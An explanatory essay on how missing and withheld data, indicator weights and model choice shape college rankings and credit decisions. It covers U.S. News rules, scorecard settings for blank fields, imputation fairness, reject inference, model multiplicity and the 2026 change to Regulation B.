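The argument for a pessimistic default is that it discourages colleges from withholding bad figures. If gaps were filled with the average, any below-average college would gain by withholding its figure, as clinic D would have. If the default were instead one standard deviation below the mean, and the figures followed a bell curve, only the lowest 16% would gain. More colleges would then have reason to report, and readers would get more real data. A low guess may also be more accurate, as it would be for a clinic that hid a bad survey.

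This argument depends on a college having the figure and choosing to hide it. Sarah Lawrence had no SAT average to report. Reed objected to rankings in general, and its spending was better than its rank suggested. Using the same default for both colleges treats them as if they were hiding bad results.

The main objection is that the ranking publishes an invented figure as if it were a measurement. In Myers's words, the magazine would "make up a number". A family comparing colleges by selectivity could not tell a college with low scores from one with no scores, and would draw a false conclusion about the students at Sarah Lawrence. The default also benefits the magazine, which needs colleges to keep sending data for its ranking. Myers concluded that a college had better comply unless it was willing to be badly misrepresented.

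To deter colleges from withholding data, a publisher could leave the cell blank and subtract an announced number of points instead of inventing a figure. Readers could then see that the college had been penalised. Putting Sarah Lawrence in an unranked group was also more honest than giving it a made-up score, though the college lost its place in the top 50. How heavily to penalise non-reporting is still a value choice, because it trades fairness to individual colleges against fuller data for applicants.

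### The rules since 2023

In 2023, after a scandal over Columbia University's data, U.S. News switched most of its ranking to data sources that cover every college. Kelchen (2023), the data editor of Washington Monthly's ranking, describes the new rules in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*. U.S. News still preferred colleges' own reports for faculty salaries, the share of full-time faculty and the student-to-faculty ratio. If a college declined to report these figures, the magazine used federal data.

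For the share of full-time faculty, the federal data were a year older and covered a broader group of staff, including part-time employees of university hospitals. The figures are real but measure something slightly different. Kelchen did not know whether reporting helped or hurt a college, but expected colleges to be checking.

The 2023 rules also penalized colleges more openly for not returning the statistical survey. U.S. News asks administrators to rate other colleges, and it began to discard the ratings from any college that had not returned the survey. This did not change the college's own score.

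For missing test scores, U.S. News adopted a rule quite unlike the one Myers described. According to *College Ranking Systems* (Barari, Newsom and colleagues, 2024), a review prepared for Vanderbilt University, U.S. News drops the test-score indicator if a college reports scores for fewer than half its students. It gives more weight to graduation rates instead, because they correlate most strongly with test scores. As with clinic C, leaving the indicator out amounts to a guess, in this case that the college does as well on test scores as on graduation rates. This favours colleges whose test scores lag behind their graduation rates.

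In the 2026 edition, published in September 2025, U.S. News ranked UCLA on 16 factors instead of 17 because the university no longer reports test scores, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking*. UCLA still came second among public universities. In 2007, by contrast, Sarah Lawrence's lack of scores put its place on the list at risk.

U.S. News said in a press release carried by WHDH (2025) that its 2026 formula used data that all schools report or that third parties can supply, and that colleges did not have to answer its surveys to be eligible. ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes* reports that 79% answered anyway, including 97 of the top 100 liberal arts colleges.

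The 2027 U.S. News rankings appeared on September 22, 2026 and cover nearly 1,700 institutions (Williams, 2026, *These are the top colleges, universities in the 2027 U.S. News rankings*). The reputation survey still accounts for 20% of the score. New College of Florida, which fell 15 places to 150th among liberal arts colleges, partly blamed the survey (Moody, 2026, *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes*). The 20% weight alone cannot show how much the survey contributed to that fall.

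### Stated weights and actual influence

As in the dean's ranking of professors, an indicator's influence also depends on how much its scores vary and how they correlate with the other indicators. Together, these can reverse the order. Suppose a ranking gives teaching half the weight, and reputation and spending a quarter each.

| College | Teaching (50%) | Reputation (25%) | Spending (25%) | Total |
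|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82 | 60 | 55 | 69.75 |
| Y | 80 | 75 | 80 | 78.75 |
| Z | 78 | 90 | 85 | 82.75 |

Teaching has the largest weight, but the final order is the reverse of the order for teaching. The teaching scores span only 4 points, so they can change the total by at most 2 points. Reputation and spending each span 30 points and can each change it by 7.5. Z scores higher than X on both, so together they add 15 points to Z's lead.

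Converting all three indicators to z-scores removes the difference in spread. The totals become −0.04 for X, 0.13 for Y and −0.08 for Z, so Y leads, but the colleges are nearly level. Reputation and spending are so closely correlated that they act almost like a single indicator with half the weight, and they nearly cancel out teaching.

The Reed students cite a 2001 analysis by Thomas Webster, who found a similar effect in the U.S. News rankings, where correlations among the criteria made their actual contributions differ substantially from their weights. In the students' elastic net models, reputation among other colleges had the largest coefficient in both editions. In 2009, one standard deviation of reputation corresponded to 6.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the graduation rate, the next largest.

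Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure of influence to two world rankings from 2008. Their estimates for the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, rescaled to total 100% before rounding, differ widely from the nominal weights.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 36% |
| Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 24% |
| Teacher-to-student ratio | 20% | 9% |
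| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 7% |

The two opinion surveys have a combined weight of 50% but about 61% of the influence. The extra influence is taken mostly from the teacher-to-student ratio, the ranking's main indicator intended to measure teaching.

The other ranking, by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives each of its six indicators a weight of either 10% or 20%, but their shares of influence range only from 14% to 19%. The indicators, which include Nobel prizes, highly cited researchers and published articles, have an average correlation of 0.68. A university that does well on one tends to do well on the rest, so halving an indicator's weight changes its influence much less than a reader would expect. By the paper's overall measure, the Shanghai ranking matched its stated weights somewhat better than the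 *Times Higher Education Supplement* did, though the margin depends on the statistical settings.

Paruolo and colleagues point out that the weights still determine how much of one indicator can make up for a loss in another. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, a point for the teacher-to-student ratio adds twice as much to a university's total as a point for recruiters' opinions. Yet recruiters' opinions have more than twice as much influence as the ratio on how universities' scores differ.

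## Missing information in credit scores

When a loan applicant leaves a field blank, the lender has to decide how to score it, much as U.S. News had to decide what to do about Sarah Lawrence's SAT average. Many lenders use a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each answer, and approve applicants whose total reaches a cut-off. The points for a blank can therefore determine whether an applicant gets the loan.

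### How a scorecard turns answers into points

MathWorks' guide to MATLAB's scorecard functions, *Credit Scorecard Modeling with Missing Values*, builds a scorecard from the records of 1,200 past customers. 803 of them repaid and 397 did not, so the overall odds of repayment are 2.02 to 1. The scorecard uses seven characteristics, including age, income, employment and housing.

The software divides each characteristic into bins, which are ranges or categories whose members all get the same points. It then calculates a weight of evidence for each bin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bin's repayment odds to the overall odds. A positive weight means that people in the bin repaid more often than customers in general.

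| Income | Repaid | Did not repay | Odds | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 29,000 | 53 | 58 | 0.91 | −0.79 | 29.4 |
| 35,000 to 40,000 | 193 | 98 | 1.97 | −0.03 | 70.1 |
| 42,000 to 47,000 | 164 | 66 | 2.48 | 0.21 | 82.4 |
| 47,000 or more | 183 | 56 | 3.27 | 0.48 | 97.0 |

A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, gives each characteristic a coefficient and predicts the logarithm of an applicant's odds. The lender converts this logarithm to a more readable scale. In the example, a score of 500 means odds of 2, and every additional 50 points doubles the odds, so 550 means odds of 4 and 450 means even odds. The odds are 2 raised to the power (score − 450) / 50.

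MathWorks' *formatpoints*, the reference page for the function that sets this scale, gives the formula for a bin's points. With the example's numbers, the formula is 71.5 + 72.1 × coefficient × weight of evidence. The software gets 71.5 by dividing the constant part of the score evenly among the seven characteristics. Income has a coefficient of 0.735, so the lowest income bin gets 71.5 + 72.1 × 0.735 × (−0.795), or 29.4 points.

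### An applicant with no recorded income

One applicant in the example is 44 years old, has no other credit card and has no recorded income. The applicant's other six characteristics earn 422 points. All 1,200 past customers had a recorded income, so the data contain no evidence about how people without a recorded income repay. The software offers four settings for this situation.

| Setting | Income points | Score | Odds of repayment | Implied risk of not repaying |
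|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoScore | none | none | none | none |
| MinPoints | 29.4 | 451.3 | 1.02 | 50% |
| ZeroWOE | 71.5 | 493.5 | 1.83 | 35% |
| MaxPoints | 97.0 | 518.9 | 2.60 | 28% |

MathWorks calculates the results for NoScore and MinPoints, and the other two rows follow from its formulas. MinPoints treats the applicant like someone who earns less than 29,000, and MaxPoints like someone who earns at least 47,000. ZeroWOE sets the weight of evidence to zero, which assumes that a missing income is neither a good sign nor a bad one. The applicant then gets about as many points as someone who earns 40,000 to 42,000.

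With a cut-off of 490, the applicant would get the loan under ZeroWOE or MaxPoints but not under MinPoints. NoScore, the default, leaves the decision to a later step, where a loan officer might phone the applicant or another program might reject every application without a score.

MathWorks describes MaxPoints as a penalty for scorecards on which a lower score is better. Here a higher score is better, so a programmer or AI agent who copied the setting from one of those scorecards would give missing information the most lenient treatment instead of the harshest, and the program would still run normally.

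The same setting covers answers that are not in the scorecard. Another applicant in the example gives "Freelancer" as employment status, but the scorecard has only "Employed" and "Unknown". By default, this applicant gets no score. Under MinPoints, the applicant gets the points for "Unknown" and scores 449, compared with 477 for "Employed". A lender that chose MinPoints to handle blank fields would also have decided how to treat freelancers.

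### Learning from past blanks

If some past customers left a field blank, the lender can give blanks their own bin and base the points on how those customers repaid. Thirty of the 1,200 past customers had no recorded age, and 19 of those 30 repaid. A missing age therefore gets 65 points, which is between the points for people in their late thirties and early forties.

This is better than choosing a fixed penalty because it uses evidence, but 30 people provide very little of it. A rough 95% confidence interval for their odds runs from 0.8 to 3.6, which includes the odds of every age group except the oldest. The user also has to switch the option on, or the software leaves out customers with a blank when it counts how many people in each bin repaid.

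A separate bin can also reward people for withholding information. Forty customers had no recorded housing status, and the scorecard gives a blank 74 points, compared with 73 for home owners and 62 for tenants. A tenant could gain 12 points by leaving the field empty, just as clinic D could gain by hiding its survey. If many tenants did this, the people with blanks would no longer resemble the 40 customers used to estimate the score.

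*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) also gives missing monthly income its own bin in two example scorecards. In both, the weight of evidence must move steadily in one direction as a characteristic increases, but the missing-income bin is exempt. The exemption makes sense because a missing value has no natural place between low and high incomes.

### One estimate for two groups

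Many models cannot handle blanks at all, so developers fill them in before training. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, proved that even the best single value can be much less accurate for one group of people than for another. Their theorem assumes that nothing else is known about the people with missing values and that, within each group, values go missing completely at random. The best value is then the one with the lowest average squared error, which is the mean of the missing cases. The difference between the two groups' average squared errors is

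| (p₂ − p₁)(m₂ − m₁)² + (v₁ − v₂) |

where p is a group's share of the missing cases, m is its mean and v is its variance.

Suppose group 1 has a mean of 60, group 2 has a mean of 40, and their variances are equal. Group 2 accounts for 30% of the missing cases. The best value to fill in is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54. This is 6 away from group 1's mean and 14 away from group 2's, so the mean squared errors are 36 and 196, each plus the shared variance. The difference is 160, which matches the formula's 0.4 × 20².

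In practice, a developer doesn't know the mean of the missing cases and usually fills in the mean of the recorded ones. If group 2 made up only 10% of the recorded cases, that mean would be 58. The squared errors would then be 4 for group 1 and 324 for group 2, and the difference would double.

Groups often differ in how much of their data is missing. Jeong and colleagues examined a US survey of high school students and their parents. The parent survey had 6 to 7% more missing values for Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students than for white and Asian students.

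The theorem is about the size of the errors, not the harm they cause. If the missing figure is income, filling in 54 makes members of group 2 look richer on average than they are, and members of group 1 look poorer. More people in group 2 would get loans, and some would be unable to repay them.

Filling in 50 would give both groups a squared error of 100 but raise the average across all missing cases from 84 to 100. Someone has to decide whether equal errors are worth the loss of accuracy. A developer could avoid this tradeoff by filling in 60 for group 1 and 40 for group 2. Jeong and colleagues suggest this only where it is legal and ethical, and a lender would have to check whether fair-lending law allows it.

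A second theorem concerns models that different people train and use. If the user fills in missing values differently from the developer, the gap in the model's performance between groups can grow by up to

K × (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂)

where K is the largest possible loss on one case, q is the share of a group's records with a missing value, and d measures how much the two ways of filling them in differ, from 0 for identical results to 1 for no overlap. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and that 5% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 have missing values. In the worst case, a model with equal error rates in training could have a gap of 25 percentage points in use.

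Such mismatches can easily happen when a developer doesn't document how they filled in missing values, or withholds the training mean because it could reveal private information. MathWorks warns that users who fill in missing values outside its scorecard functions are responsible for treating new data the same way.

### Why no method works for every model

Jeong and colleagues also proved that no way of filling in missing values is fair for every later task. A method succeeds for the class of models the developer will choose from, such as linear models or decision trees, if the filled-in data allow at least one model in that class to be both accurate and about equally accurate for the two groups. The theorem shows that, for some data, the methods that succeed for one class all fail for another.

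The effect of filling in missing values depends on the model class. Suppose a developer fills in missing incomes with −1. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can separate these cases by testing whether income is below zero. A simple linear model would treat −1 as an extremely low income. Filling in the mean would suit the linear model better, but it would make missing incomes hard for the tree to separate from average ones.

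The theorem means that a developer can't certify a cleaned dataset as fair without knowing which models others will train on it, though not every dataset necessarily has this conflict. This limit matters when one person or agent cleans the data and another builds the model.

Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, pointed out that filling in a missing value also hides the fact that it was missing, which may itself help to predict the outcome. They proved that, under a fairness constraint, this loss of information can reduce the best achievable accuracy by almost 33 percentage points in the worst case, however much data the developer has. A simple remedy is to add columns that record which values were missing. In their experiments, models with these columns consistently achieved better combinations of fairness and accuracy than models trained on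 filled-in data alone.

In lending, however, such a column lets the model score people partly on whether they answered. As with clinic C's survey, whether that is reasonable depends on why the figure is missing.

### When dropping records did better

Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026) directly compared common methods for handling missing data in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*. They used three datasets standard in fairness research: 1,000 German credit records, US census records on income, and records of criminal defendants in Florida. They deleted values at a rate of 50% to make any effects easier to see, then either dropped the incomplete records or filled in the gaps, and trained four kinds of model. To measure fairness, they compared how often the models gave each group a favourable prediction, both overall and separately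 for people with good and bad actual outcomes.

Dropping incomplete records gave the fairest results on average. Filling gaps with the most common value, or with values from the most similar records, gave the least fair results. In the German credit data, the fairer combinations tended to be less accurate, but the other two datasets showed no clear tradeoff. The reason values were missing had little effect.

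These results are useful for training a model, but not for deciding what to do with an incomplete application. Bhatti and colleagues tested every model on complete records, but a lender can't drop an applicant who is waiting for an answer. Dropping incomplete records also works less well when few are left, and statisticians generally advise against it because the remaining records may not be representative.

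*An Empirical Evaluation of Missing Value Imputation Strategies for Credit Default Prediction* (Luo, 2026) compared five methods on three consumer-credit datasets, with 10 to 50% of values removed. Two methods based on decision trees performed best at high rates of missing data. Simple filling lost more accuracy when values were not missing at random, especially for applicants with little credit history. Luo measured accuracy but did not compare demographic groups, so the study can't confirm the fairness results. Both studies still give a reason not to fill in a typical value just because it is easiest.

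### Adults without a credit score

Some applicants are missing much more than one field. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, estimated that 25.9 million American adults had no credit record in December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, June 2025) cut this to 13.5 million, but raised the estimated number of adults who had a record but no score from 17.2 million to 29.7 million.

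| Estimate for 2010 | No record | Record but no score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2015 | 11.0% | 8.3% | 80.7% |
| Not counting files that contain only inquiries | 12.0% | 7.4% | 80.7% |
| Also using the more complete data | 5.8% | 12.7% | 81.6% |

The second row changed because of a decision about what counts as a credit record. The 2015 report counted files that contain only inquiries, which are entries showing that someone, such as a lender, asked to see a person's file. The correction excludes these files because they show no history of using credit. This moved about 1% of adults, or more than two million people, into the group with no record.

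The change in the third row mostly corrected an omission that the CFPB discovered after publishing the report. The original data left out everyone whose file contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Switching to a more complete sample reduced the share of adults without a record by 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 14.5 million people. Most of them had a record but no score.

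The 17.2 million figure comes from the second row of the table, but the 25.9 million figure comes from the first. The 8.3% published in 2015 corresponds to about 19.5 million people, so the number with an unscored record rose by about 10 million from the published estimate, not 12.5 million.

The correction changed the total share of adults without a score much less, with the two groups together falling from 19.3% of adults in the original estimate to 18.5% in the final one. Someone with only an inquiry on file has no score under either definition, so the definition matters less to a lender that relies on scores than to an agency planning a programme for people with no credit record. For the agency, it affects how many people the programme appears to need to reach. An AI agent asked to count adults without a credit record would also have to decide whether to include people with only an inquiry,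 and the wording of the request would not settle it.

Whether a record has a score also depends on the scoring model. Records can go unscored because they are stale, with no recent activity, or because they contain too little information, but each model defines these terms differently. The CFPB therefore calls these records "unscored" rather than "unscorable". Using the corrected method and the same scoring model, it estimates that 2.7% of adults had no record in 2020 and 9.8% had a record without a score.

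### How would refused applicants have repaid?

Lenders also don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. They train a model on the outcomes of people who received loans, but use it to judge everyone who applies. Reject inference is the practice of estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid and using those estimates to train the model.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those applicants defaulted. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. Reject inference methods narrow this range by adding assumptions. The paper's author helped apply one of these methods to the same records in 2013, but the paper argues that the data do not identify what that method is supposed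 to correct.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good evidence from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans to people it would normally refuse. In this group, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained models using different ways of handling refused applicants and tested them on the random group.

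| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label each by predicted risk | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column assumes the lender accepts the safest 20 to 40% of applicants. Parcelling sorts refused applicants into bands of predicted risk and labels a certain share of each band as bad. Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, labels refused applicants only if they are neither too different from the accepted ones nor too similar to them and its predictions for them are confident.

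Labelling every refused applicant as bad did worst by a wide margin. Like the MinPoints setting, it assumes the worst about people for whom the lender has no data. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20 to 40%. Combined with the two rates of bad loans, this suggests that 16 to 27% of refused applicants would have repaid, but the labels trained the model to score similar applicants as bad risks.

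The more careful methods brought modest gains at best, and two of the three accepted slightly more bad loans than a model that ignored refused applicants. According to *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can raise accuracy while sharply reducing recall, the share of relevant cases that the model finds. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* tests another method on a large real-world dataset and also reports a tradeoff between standard accuracy and performance on refused applicants.

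An ordinary test would not reliably show which treatment is best, because it uses only accepted borrowers. In the Monedo data, estimates of a model's AUC from such tests were off by about 0.12, far more than the differences between the better methods. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to about 0.01 by adding refused applicants to the test. They gave these applicants random outcomes based on their estimated risk, repeated the test many times and averaged the results.

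Reject inference may also affect groups unequally. The conference abstract *Reject Inference* points out that if past decisions refused members of a protected group unfairly often, estimates based on those decisions could amplify the unfairness. Leaving out refused applicants doesn't avoid the problem, because the model then learns only from applicants those same decisions accepted.

Some applicants have no comparable borrower. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, but none to the 180,903 applicants with a credit score below 660 or the 23,097 with no recorded score. LendingClub may have refused the second group for reasons other than the missing score. Still, anyone building a scorecard from these loans would have no data for the missing-score bin and would have to choose its points without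 evidence.

A lender could fill the empty bin by approving some of these applicants at random, as Monedo did. But about 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments. The lender would have to weigh the harm to such borrowers and its own losses against more accurate decisions about later applicants.

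## Choosing among equally accurate models in lending

After deciding how to treat blank fields and refused applicants, a lender still has to choose a model. Usually, many models are about equally accurate but refuse different people, so the instruction to "predict default as accurately as possible" doesn't determine which one to use. Until July 2026, US credit regulation gave lenders a reason to compare such models for their effects on women and minority applicants. A new federal rule has removed much of that reason, especially outside mortgage lending.

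### Ten applicants and two models

Suppose five women and five men apply for loans of the same size. Three of the women and three of the men would repay.

| Applicants | Would repay | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | refuse | refuse |
| Bea | yes | refuse | approve |
| Cleo | yes | approve | approve |
| Dot, Eve | no | refuse | refuse |
| Finn | yes | approve | refuse |
| Gus, Hal | yes | approve | approve |
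| Ian, Jon | no | refuse | refuse |

Each model is right about eight of the ten applicants. Each approves four people, all of whom repay, and rejects two others who would have repaid, so the lender earns the same from both. But Model 1 approves 20% of the women and 60% of the men, while Model 2 approves 40% of each. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, use a similar pair of models to illustrate model multiplicity.

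A model can be wrong about exactly two of ten people in 45 ways. In 15 of them, it refuses two people who would repay, as both models do here. Nine of those 15 give women and men equal approval rates, three favour men and three favour women. With 100 applicants and 20 errors, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives the general number of sets of decisions with nearly equal accuracy as B^N, where N is the number of people and B rises from 1 to 2 as the tolerance for error grows. A real model could not produce most of these sets, because it has to treat similar applicants similarly, but many usually remain.

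Lenders also can't measure accuracy exactly. If two models disagree about 10% of applicants and the lender tests them on 1,000 people, the difference in their measured accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point. A one-point lead may be due to chance.

Choosing Model 2 over Model 1 gives Bea a loan and denies one to Finn, and both of them would have repaid. The models are equally accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either outcome. A lender could prefer Model 2 because it treats the two groups more equally, but that is a value choice that isn't part of the request to predict default.

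### Models that differ only in their random seed

Statisticians have discussed this problem since at least 2001, when Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, applied the idea to the whole process of training a model. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data (data not used in training). These models may behave differently when conditions change, and the developer can't tell from the usual test which one the pipeline has returned.

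To look for such differences, the researchers retrained models, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices, such as a network's starting values. They then ran stress tests on the models to check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a weak predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

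Another experiment is closer to the lending problem because it concerns stereotypes. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. In the stress test, the versions compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The researchers then measured how closely each version's associations followed the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to accuracy, so a developer could have chosen a version with weaker stereotypes and lost little or no accuracy.

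Lenders often use logistic regression, which normally gives the same result whatever the random seed. But their pipelines can still be underspecified, because developers make other arbitrary choices, such as which of two closely related characteristics to include or how to fill in a missing income. D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in 1,000 simple linear models they built to predict eye pressure from genes. Each model used a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The models performed similarly on British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients the study classed as non-British. The correlation between the models' rankings in the two groups was only 0.135.

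Two models can even make identical decisions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier study of two credit-scoring models that agreed on every case, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A lender that compared only the models' decisions would miss this difference, which matters under discrimination law.

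### How many applicants get conflicting decisions?

The share of applicants with conflicting decisions depends heavily on how many models one compares. Models 1 and 2 disagree about two people in ten. Two models that are each wrong about 20% of applicants can disagree about at most 40%, if they never make the same mistake. But if five such models are each wrong about a different pair of people, then for each of the ten applicants, one model disagrees with the other four.

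In practice, models trained on the same data share many of their mistakes. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images, a third of the maximum that their accuracy allowed. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that predict reoffending. The problem depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, not just on how many good models exist, so it may be "far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests".

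*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) measured how often similarly accurate models disagree, using nine public credit datasets with 1,000 to 251,503 records each. For each dataset, automated software trained up to 20 models of four kinds, from logistic regression to neural networks. Cavus kept the models whose AUC was within 5% of the best model's, which were at least 45% of the models on every dataset. Cavus then calculated, for each applicant, how often these models' decisions differed from the best model's.

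Disagreement fell disproportionately on people in the rarer outcome class, which in credit data usually means those who default. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research that found it also fell disproportionately on demographic minorities, which is a separate finding. The same research found that disagreement is greatest near the cut-off between approval and refusal.

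Cavus also found that calibration, a routine last step that adjusts a model's predicted risks to match how often people default, can change who gets conflicting decisions. It reduced disagreement when the original models were badly calibrated, but when they were already well calibrated it could increase both the disagreement and the calibration error, particularly if the method was flexible and the data were few. Someone who wanted to refuse a particular applicant could therefore try several respectable calibration methods until one gave that result, and the model's overall performance would still look normal.

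Two features of the study limit what a lender can learn from it. Its 5% tolerance is so generous that four of the five models tested on Monedo's loans would count as equals, although they differed in how many bad loans they accepted. Cavus also used a cut-off of 50% predicted risk for every dataset, but in the most unbalanced one the rarer outcome occurs in only about 5% of cases. A lender with such data would refuse people at a much lower risk, so different applicants would be close to the cut-off.

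Developers can reduce disagreement between models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested an algorithm called Reconcile on five datasets, including the German credit records, and found that it made competing models' predictions almost identical. This would spare Bea and Finn a decision that depends on which model the lender happened to pick. It wouldn't necessarily make the decision fairer, because the models could all reject Bea.

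### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that lenders should have a legal duty to look for models like Model 2. Their argument starts from disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects. A case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that the policy disadvantages a protected group, for example that a credit model approves fewer women.
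2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a policy that serves the same need with less unequal results.

The third step is very difficult for a rejected applicant, who has neither the lender's data nor its software. The lender has both, and its developers already train and compare many candidate models to find an accurate one, so recording each candidate's approval rates by group would add fairly little work. Black and colleagues also argue that a lender can't reasonably call a model "necessary" if a modest search would have found an equally accurate one with less unequal results. They would therefore require lenders to conduct a reasonable search before using a model with a disparate impact.

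Some legal history supports Black and colleagues' proposal. Soon after the US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the three steps above, which left it to the person suing to show that an alternative existed. But in 1978 four federal agencies told employers that justifying a hiring test included making a reasonable search for alternatives. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the cases are inconsistent, so their proposal is better understood as an argument for what the law should require than as a description of settled law.

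The main practical example is Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning. An independent monitor searched for alternatives to Upstart's model and found some that performed comparably and had less disparate impact, even though the search didn't cover every stage of development. A limited search can therefore succeed, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it will.

The claim that fairer models exist is less secure than the claim that other models exist. Multiplicity guarantees that other models will make different decisions, but those decisions could be less equal. A lender that started with Model 2 would find no model with a smaller gap, because Model 2's gap is already zero. Black and colleagues reply that a lender looking only at accuracy is unlikely to have found the fairest model by luck. That is plausible when the lender's model has a large gap and makes many errors, and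 they accept that there is less room for improvement when a model makes few errors.

### What a search can and cannot find

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a court can't tell whether a proposed model is better just from its accuracy and equality on existing data. Suppose a plaintiff proposes a rule that approves only the people in the lender's old records who repaid and everyone who has applied since. If no two applicants are identical, the rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap in approval rates between groups on the new ones. But it is useless for lending, because it memorises past outcomes and approves every recent applicant, whether or not they are likely to repay.

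No court would accept that rule, but flexible models can memorise data in less obvious ways. Developers normally guard against this by testing on held-out data, but by the time of a lawsuit, both sides may have seen all the available data. New applicants' loans may take years to run, and the lender will never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to project how a model will perform on future applicants, using a standard of reasonableness that accounts for the proposed model's complexity.

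A lender searching by itself can be misled in the same way. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates, and each measurement is typically off by 2 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average about 6.3 points. In practice, the errors would be partly correlated because the lender tests every model on the same applicants, but some of the apparent reduction in the gap would still be due to chance. The lender can check this by testing its chosen model on applicants it did not use in the search.

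The accuracy a lender requires also limits how far it can narrow a gap in approval rates. Suppose half the applicants are men, and 80% of the men and 60% of the women would repay. A perfect model would approve them at those rates, a gap of 20 percentage points. Equal approval rates would require wrong decisions for at least 10% of all applicants, so a model with equal rates could be at most 90% accurate. Equal rates are possible in principle at 80% accuracy, but the lender would still need data that let it distribute the errors in a way that closes the gap.

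Laufer and colleagues prove that searching for a model with a smaller gap and the same value to the lender is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But the proof concerns the worst case, and they describe the limit as weak and unlikely to be prohibitive in practice, so it doesn't by itself explain why a lender didn't search. When they generated alternative models at random and tested them on fresh data, some had smaller gaps, sometimes without reducing the value to the lender.

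Their results therefore support a duty to search reasonably for a less discriminatory model, but not a duty to find the least discriminatory one. They also give lenders a reason to set aside some data for a final check, because otherwise neither the lender nor a court can tell whether an improvement is real or due to chance.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must follow it. From 1977 the regulation included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule stating that the act does not impose disparate-impact liability, according to Mayer Brown's *CFPB sued over fair lending rule under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026). The rule, which took effect on July 21, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying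 and limits lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) notes that the CFPB removed the regulation's references to the effects test and added a statement that the act does not provide for one.

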